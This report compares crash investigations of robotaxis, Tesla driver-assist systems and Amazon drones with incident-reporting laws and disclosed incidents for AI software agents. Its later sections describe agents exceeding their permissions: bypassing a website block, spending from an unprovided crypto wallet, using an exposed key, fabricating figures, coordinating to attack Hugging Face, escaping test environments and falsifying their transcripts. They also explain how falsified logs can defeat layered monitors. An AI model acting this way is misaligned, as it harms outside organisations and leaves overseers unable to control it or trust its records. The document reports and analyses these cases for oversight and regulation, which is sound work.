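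Cars have also changed since the reviewed experiments, which date from 2000 to 2018. Many newer ones have cameras that monitor the driver. These may catch people who look away, but more reliable automation gives drivers less reason to expect a failure. A commuter might use such a car for a year before it misses an obstacle, and a 30-minute session can't reproduce the trust that builds over that year.

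## Accident investigations and recalls

Crash investigators can study how people behave after months with a system that almost always works, and they can read the machine's logs, which are often precise to a fraction of a second. Since 2018, they have repeatedly found that the last safeguard, usually a person, failed after a company had come to depend on it. Some of the most dangerous behavior they examined had never appeared in a federal crash report.

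The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. NHTSA's defect investigations, which can lead to a recall, start with a preliminary evaluation and may move to an engineering analysis. After a recall, the agency can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

### The Uber test crash in Tempe

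On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was traveling at 45 mph. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

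Uber's self-driving SUV was about 370 feet from the pedestrian when it detected her. With a half-second delay and firm braking on a dry road, it could have stopped in about 130 feet. But Uber's engineers had made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, and the system did not identify a bicycle moving into its path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 feet away and could no longer stop in time. The car hit her at 39 mph, though full braking at that point could have cut its speed to about 18 mph.

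Uber had designed the system not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to intervene. The company had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The operator was therefore the only safeguard, and a camera inside the car recorded her looking down toward her phone for a long period. She looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

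The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. That ranking is open to argument, because long stretches of uneventful supervision predictably make people inattentive and Uber had removed equipment that might have compensated.

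Arizona suspended Uber's testing. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reported that the NTSB called on federal regulators to create a review process for automated test vehicles before they use public roads. Federal rules do not require such a review.

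### Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla sells two Level 2 systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 after cars using it hit parked emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. That stage usually leads to a recall decision within a year, according to Krisher (2022) in *An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious*, but this one took 18 months. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver.

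By the time NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it had linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most drivers in takeover experiments respond to a clear request in less time than that, but Autopilot often issued no request. NHTSA also concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that people could use so freely.

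The investigation also revealed a gap in the crash counts. Tesla received automatic data mainly from crashes in which an air bag or similar device deployed. NHTSA calculated that air bags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to police, so Tesla could be unaware of many crashes with Autopilot on.

NHTSA immediately opened a recall query into whether the update was adequate. It soon identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also questioned why drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

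The main FSD investigation concerns crashes in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after Tesla reported four such crashes under the Standing General Order, which is how the agency intended the reporting rule to work. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla had added software to detect when their view was degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software either failed to detect the degraded view or issued no alert until just before impact.

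A driver who gets no warning has little reason to think the cameras have stopped detecting the car ahead. The owner's manual may include a general statement that glare can impair the system, but that is little help at 65 mph to a driver who can see the road clearly.

Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In August 2025, the agency opened a separate audit because many of Tesla's crash reports arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

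NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles and was one of three FSD investigations open at the time, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Another, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of those crashes, a car using FSD ran a red light at an intersection and hit another vehicle.

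*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) is based on federal filings in November. The filings show only that a system was reported as engaged, not that it caused the crash, and redactions make it hard for outsiders to find out more. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained to NHTSA in June that the agency's data had dangerous gaps and that Tesla was promoting FSD with misleading safety statistics.

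NHTSA also opened an audit of Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi on September 3, 2026, the day it entered service, to find out how much Tesla's certification of the car relied on deciding that some equipment standards did not apply to it (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)). In October the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner's evidence was three links to video footage (NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)).

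### The Cruise crash and the missing 20 feet

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet toward the side of the road. She survived with serious injuries.

The car moved a second time because its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull out of traffic after one. Leaving the lane is a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition after a minor scrape, but it is dangerous when a person is under the car. Engineers hired to review the crash found that one of the car's cameras had shown the woman's legs throughout.

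Cruise filed its first report to NHTSA on time. That report described the initial impact, but neither it nor the ten-day update mentioned the dragging. Cruise employees had shown officials a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging at the end, and a law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

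California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, and to pay $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. The state's Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500. General Motors, which owned Cruise and had spent about $10 billion on it, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

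The fines were small for a company of that size. The permit suspension did far more damage, and only the state could impose it.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. With Waymo's cars covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

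NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of why its cars sometimes failed to wait for school buses. Waymo had programmed the cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles," including school buses. In August 2025 it released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

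The problem arose from the way two functions interacted, so checking each one separately would probably have missed it. No part had failed, and the instruction not to block buses had not caused this problem before the update. Waymo found the cause in October, updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

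The Austin school district had documented 19 violations using cameras on its buses, according to Good Morning America. The head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to ask Waymo whether it had stopped operating at the times the district had requested, and whether it would recall the software (NHTSA). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer cited the company's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians. That crash record is real, but it did not reveal this defect because nobody had been hit.

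Violations continued after the update. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children, and sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no. The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. This account, from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is preliminary, and the board had not yet determined a probable cause.

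In this case the car had stopped, then passed the bus because of a remote worker's advice. Remote assistance can correct the automation's mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones, especially if the worker sees less than the car does or has to answer quickly. Five human drivers also wrongly passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and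 the authorities act. The first event Waymo traced to the defect, for example, produced no citation.

### Closed freeways and flooded roads

Waymo's next two recalls concerned roads that its cars should not have entered. On April 20, 2026, an empty car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo described an interim remedy that kept its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high, while it developed a permanent one.

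Waymo responded the same day by narrowing its operational design domain. A company that controls its whole fleet can do this much faster than it can retrain software. The public learned of the change only because a recall report has to describe the remedy.

In the construction-zone recall, Waymo's first fix missed part of the problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix on April 11 and 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding other hazards. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after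 some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to a video report about a couple who said their robotaxi sped through a construction zone with police following.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognizes construction zones better and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a construction zone and resumed freeway service on June 25.

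The recalled software dated back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for years before the cars drove through enough freeway construction zones to reveal it.

### The San Francisco blackout and emergency crews

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and cars waiting for an answer blocked traffic and added to congestion, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

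A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. In an invented example, ten workers each need 30 seconds per request and so answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes. Planning for an average day does not prevent this, because a blackout makes every car send the same request at once.

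Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the robotaxi problems during the power outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking roads after an earthquake or during a fire. A disaster like that could also cut the phone connection, in which case adding remote workers would not help.

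Waymo said within days that it would update its software to handle power outages better (Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025)). California opened its own investigation (Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*). At a later city hearing, Waymo apologized and said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too heavily on first responders to move disabled cars, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

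In the months before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023, local officials had already documented dozens of cases of self-driving cars stopping unexpectedly and blocking traffic.

Almost three years later, in July 2026, NHTSA demanded that companies stop such interference. A vehicle that cannot safely interact with first responders "is a danger to the general public," the Department of Transportation said, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive robotaxis out of the way, and he planned meetings with the companies (Claims Journal).

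The demand created no new rule, but NHTSA could enforce it by treating interference as a safety defect and seeking recalls. No federal standard sets how quickly a robotaxi must clear an emergency scene. California requires robotaxis to do so within two minutes of an official order.

### Amazon's delivery drones

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed four minutes apart during tests in Oregon on December 16, 2024. Nobody was hurt. Each drone cut power to its six propellers in midair, one at 217 feet and the other at 183 feet, according to DroneXL (2025). Ignoring air resistance, the higher one would have hit the ground at about 80 mph.

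Amazon's MK30 drones measured their height with lidar, which times reflected laser pulses. Faulty readings led the software to register a landing and switch off the propellers, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, which cited Bloomberg. A recent software change had made the sensors more sensitive. Earlier models had "squat switches," metal prongs that confirmed contact with the ground, but Amazon left them off the MK30.

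Two drones running the same software failed in the same way within minutes of each other. A squat switch is crude, but it fails for different reasons than a laser sensor, so a drone with both could have kept flying when the two disagreed.

Accounts differ on what disturbed the lidar, though how the failure happened is much better established. Bloomberg blamed rain, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

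Amazon stopped deliveries in early 2025, citing a related concern that dust in Arizona could distort altitude readings. In March the FAA approved changes to the drone, including changes to its altitude sensing, and deliveries resumed in April, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Amazon said it now combined several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading could not cause a crash, but it would not describe how.

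Waymo, by comparison, did not need NHTSA's approval for its school-bus fix and had installed it in every affected car three weeks before filing the recall. Requiring approval gives someone outside the company a chance to catch a bad fix, but it also delays good fixes. That delay matters more for robotaxis still carrying passengers than for grounded drones.

Another MK30 crashed on February 21, 2025, while Amazon was testing its emergency landing function. Staff had put a cart in the delivery area and deliberately flown a second drone overhead, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Finding a weakness in a test like this, with nobody underneath, is much safer than finding it in a crash over a customer's yard.

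Later accidents happened in service. In October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and their batteries caught fire. In November, another MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, just after a delivery. It then made the kind of emergency landing Amazon had been testing, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. Although the drone did not avoid the cable, its failure handling worked.

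The FAA investigated the Waco incident, but the NTSB said it did not meet the board's threshold (Flying). In 2022, the board had changed its definition of a drone accident to cover substantial damage to any drone with an airworthiness approval, whatever its weight, which made the Oregon crashes reportable. The definition still excludes near misses and collisions that do little damage.

### How the cases came to light

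The Standing General Order accounts for only some of these cases.

| Case | Main source of the first information | Crash report due under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Uber in Tempe | police | no, the order began in 2021 |
| Tesla FSD in poor visibility | company crash reports | yes |
| Cruise in San Francisco | emergency crews and company video | yes, but Cruise left out the dragging |
| Waymo and school buses | press, then cameras on buses | no, unless a car hit something |
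| Waymo in construction zones | company monitoring and passengers | no, unless a car hit something |
| San Francisco blackout | residents, press and city officials | no, unless a car hit something |

The order works best when a car hits somebody and the company reports it candidly. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The company said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, although no video had gone viral and no police force had complained.

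NHTSA's evidence about Waymo's school bus violations depended on Austin happening to have cameras on its buses. A district without cameras might have had just as many violations and known about few of them. The higher count, 19 recorded violations to Atlanta's six, therefore does not show that Waymo's cars behaved worse in Austin.

Nor can anyone calculate failure rates from these incidents. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, during which its cars drove roughly 14 million miles, or a little under one citation per million miles. A failure rate would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they drove past. Twelve violations would be 1% of 1,200 encounters but 0.01% of 120,000. Similarly, one wrong answer from a remote worker in the January case cannot show whether such errors happen once in a hundred requests or once in a million.

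As part of its recall query, NHTSA could ask Waymo for the missing number, which is how many school buses its vehicles have encountered. Waymo's software already has to recognize each school bus to stop for it, so the company can probably count them.

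## Incident reports and disclosed limits for software agents

The evidence on a robotaxi's safety includes crash reports, miles driven and sometimes a published operating domain. Only partial equivalents of this evidence exist for software agents. California requires some AI developers to report the most serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. The EU has a similar reporting duty but has postponed most of the rules it depends on. None of these laws clearly covers the agent incidents that became public in 2026, and none requires a company to report how many tasks its agents carry out.

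### Reporting duties in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. Under the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

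SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. The first is death or injury caused by an outsider stealing or tampering with a model, and the second is death or injury caused by the developer losing control of one. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

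New York's RAISE Act covers similar companies and incidents but allows 72 hours for reporting instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may accept federal rules as an alternative for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. In practice, a company covered by both states' laws will have to meet New York's deadline.

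Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in access to essential services. They must report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, according to Latham & Watkins. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns.

In July 2026 the EU delayed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 can have little effect until those rules apply, whatever its formal start date.

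The table compares these duties with NHTSA's Standing General Order. The comparison is an inference from the texts and does not appear in the laws.

| | Standing General Order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | in force | in force | from January 1, 2027 | little effect before December 2027 |
| Who reports | named carmakers, suppliers, developers and operators | frontier model developers | frontier model developers | providers of high-risk systems |
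| What triggers a report | a crash, even a scrape in many cases | injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer | close to California's | serious harm to people, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, or breach of fundamental rights |
| Deadline | five days, or monthly for minor crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, sooner for deaths and major disruption |
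| Public access | most of each report | no individual reports | no individual reports | no individual reports |
| Miles, tasks or hours | no | no | no | no |

The rules differ most in what triggers a report. California's threshold for property damage is $1 billion, a million times the $1,000 that NHTSA uses to separate out minor crashes. An agent could destroy $100 million of a company's data without causing a critical safety incident under California's law, as long as nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Other laws, such as data breach laws, might still require the company to notify somebody.

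The deadlines also start at different points. A carmaker has five days from when it receives notice of a crash, while an AI developer in California has 15 days from when it discovers the incident. The California rule therefore gives a developer little legal reason to search old logs. Consumer Reports found the same weakness in how NHTSA's rule applies to carmakers that do not collect crash data.

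SB 53 also requires only the model's developer to report. If a small company builds a bookkeeping agent on somebody else's model, it will probably learn of a serious error first but doesn't have to report it. NHTSA's order avoids this gap by covering both the manufacturers and the operators of automated vehicles.

California also lets the public report incidents (Goodwin, 2025). The state may share a developer's report with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but outside researchers will get only annual summaries without company names. They could not check a company's reports against other evidence the way Virginia wants to check NHTSA's.

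### What agents did in 2026

The most detailed public record comes from OpenAI, which started a page of agent incidents after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. By October 16 the page listed 19 cases. The earliest dated from January and most from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

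In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had first blocked its request. In another, on June 26, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. OpenAI discovered the payment in September, at least 67 days later. Even if SB 53 had covered the case, its 15-day reporting period would have started only when OpenAI discovered the payment.

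Other cases caused no obvious damage. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes a model answering questions about company earnings. It found and used an access key that somebody had left exposed online, and when it still could not find the figures, it made them up. All six incidents in that disclosure came from unreleased models or training runs. The total of 19 therefore combines invented numbers in a test with intrusions into other organizations' systems, much as a total of car crashes combines scrapes with deaths.

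OpenAI also left at least one incident unpublished, in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May. After outside researchers documented the edits, the company said it had not disclosed them because the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared," according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) then reported that agents had reached other websites, including a Vanderbilt University page, which they requested tens of thousands of times. While doing so, they wrote one user's access key into a publicly readable log.

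Anthropic has said that its models, like OpenAI's, escaped a testing environment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. A company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither, just as carmakers with good crash data can look worse in NHTSA's files. OpenAI's 19 cases are good evidence that its agents sometimes exceed their permissions, but not that they do so more often than a competitor's agents.

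Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events." He is right about most of the events, since nobody died or was injured. The Hugging Face break-in is less clear, because some agents tried to falsify their own records. California would have to decide whether they deceived the developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk, and whether the exclusion for tests applied. California's law would be more useful if a company did not have to settle those questions before deciding whether to report.

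The EU code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI signed, sets reporting deadlines of five days for serious security breaches and 15 days for serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that thousands of unauthorized wiki edits do not fit either category cleanly.

In September OpenAI adopted a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, its term for models acting against human intentions (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). The framework includes many events that the laws leave out, but OpenAI decides what it includes and can change it. Companies could let their voluntary self-assessments for NHTSA go out of date without penalty, which is a reason not to depend on OpenAI's framework.

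### An outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the closest thing to an NTSB investigation of an agent incident. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit known software flaws, and it intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

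METR was far less independent than the NTSB. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, and the scope excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing for its experiments. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its editing and redaction decisions.

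Those limits do not make the findings unreliable. METR stood by its conclusions and said the redactions removed nothing important to them, except in cases it had marked. OpenAI also supplied more data after the investigators complained of gaps. But OpenAI had to consent at every stage, and a company with more to hide could have refused. OpenAI wrote in September that decisions about AI need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine."

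The logs were also a problem. Investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. In roughly 7% of those they evaluated, the agent had falsified part of the record, though only on a small scale. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Uber's car in Tempe could not rewrite its log before investigators arrived, which is one reason the investigators could time the operator's steering to a fiftieth of a second. To protect the record in the same way, an agent's developer would have to keep a copy of the log where the agent cannot change it.

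*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what companies should put in an incident report and what they should keep for investigators, with particular attention to the tools an agent used and its written reasoning. In one of its examples, an agent with access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable. Without a record of each command, an investigator could not tell whether the agent had misunderstood the request or a tool had misreported the result. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

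### What developers disclose about limits and tests

No US rule requires the maker of a software agent to state an operating domain. Such a statement would have to describe permissions instead of roads and weather. An agent that books travel might have two hours to finish, with permission to charge up to $800 to one credit card and to email only the user. The statement should also list which actions need a person's approval and which kinds of task the developer has not tested.

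Developers of software agents publish little about safety testing. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026, examined public information on 30 agents. It found no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. Developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that the index considered the most autonomous. Companies may run tests that they don't publish, so the index can't show how carefully they test.

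An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because a model that could only answer questions can delete a customer's files once a developer connects it to a file system. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of instructions for software developers, discloses that the company's monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Customers can ignore that advice.

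The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, has begun work on agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comment on agent security, and in February it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Another part of NIST has proposed a project on how to identify agents and control what they are authorized to do. Such standards could give developers a common way to write down an agent's permissions, as SAE's terms do for a car's operating domain. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

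### Safety cases for AI models

A developer could also write a safety case for a model or an agent. Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- **Inability:** The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** The model might try, but monitoring and restrictions would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
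- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

The inability argument is the easiest to test, because a developer can give the model dangerous tasks and record whether it fails. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and it can't rule out small harms, since any agent that can edit files can also damage them.

Developers of capable agents therefore depend more on control. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and a second check misses 10%. If the two fail independently, only one harmful action in 1,000 gets past both. But if both read a transcript that an agent has falsified, they can miss the same action, and the second check may add nothing. The Hugging Face break-in would have disproved two claims in such an argument, that the agents could not communicate with each other and that their transcripts were accurate.

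As with cars, the value of a safety case depends on whether someone outside the company looks for the weak step in its argument. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risk, along with summaries of their risk assessments, but it does not require a safety case for each agent or version.

### What counts as a crash

Some software agent failures are as obvious as a car crash, which usually leaves a dent, an injury or a witness. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a database that software compiles from news reports, classifies the deletions as an "incident" because users suffered actual harm.

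Other failures leave no sign that a victim would notice. An agent that copies a private file leaves the original in place. An agent that invents an earnings figure may produce a report that looks complete, and a reader who relies on it may lose money months later without learning why.

Companies have tried to find such cases through indirect signs. OpenAI used AI models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. These were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for model behavior. This method helps in choosing conversations for review, but it works badly for harm the user never notices, because a person who believes a false figure has no reason to be annoyed.

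Monitoring an agent's actions avoids that problem. When OpenAI used a model to monitor its internal agents, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, and the monitor flagged every case that staff had reported separately, according to AiNews. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the agents, so the total is not a count of accidents. The comparison with staff reports shows only that the monitor caught what people had already noticed.

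A better definition for agents might be any action outside the permissions the user or developer gave, whether or not it did visible harm. The hospital download, the wallet payment and the wiki edits would all count. A company could often check this against a written list of permissions without estimating damage.

This definition would miss harm done within the agent's permissions, such as an authorized payment to the wrong supplier, and would include trivial events, such as opening the wrong public web page. A regulator would still need severity levels. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, rates each one by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection. Twenty-five involve both. A regulator could require fast reports of serious overreach or concealment and monthly totals for the rest, as NHTSA does with serious and minor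 crashes.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries for lessons on AI, including when to require reports, when to rely on voluntary ones and how to handle near misses. A confidential channel like aviation's could suit reports of unauthorized agent actions that an engineer notices and stops before they cause harm.

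### What could replace the mile

Suppose an agent completes a million tasks without a known incident. Each task takes six minutes and 50 actions. By the zero-failure formula used for cars, its developer could be 95% confident of any of these:

| Unit | Total | Incident rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 1 million | 3 per million tasks |
| Action | 50 million | 0.06 per million actions |
| Hour | 100,000 | 30 per million hours |

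All three rates describe the same record, but a company that wanted to look safe would report incidents per action. Most actions are harmless, such as opening a file, so counting them makes the rate look very low.

Tasks vary too much in length to be a good unit for measuring incident rates. If an agent had one incident every 10,000 hours at a steady rate, a six-minute task would carry a risk of one in 100,000 and a 20-hour task a risk of about one in 500. A per-task rate based on short tasks would understate the risk once customers gave the agent longer ones. Measuring incidents per hour corrects for task length, but not for what the agent is able to do in that time.

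A particular danger is best measured per opportunity to cause it, just as a self-driving car's handling of stopped school buses is best measured per bus rather than per mile. If the agent could have deleted a customer's live database in only 2,000 of its million tasks and never did, its record would show only that it does so in fewer than 0.15% of such tasks, or about one in 670. A customer with a live database needs this figure.

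Undetected incidents weaken the result further. If the developer would notice only a fifth of wrongful deletions, the limit rises to 0.75%, or about one in 130. Late detection has a similar effect until the incidents are found. OpenAI didn't find several of June's incidents until August or September, so a count made at the end of June would have been much too low.

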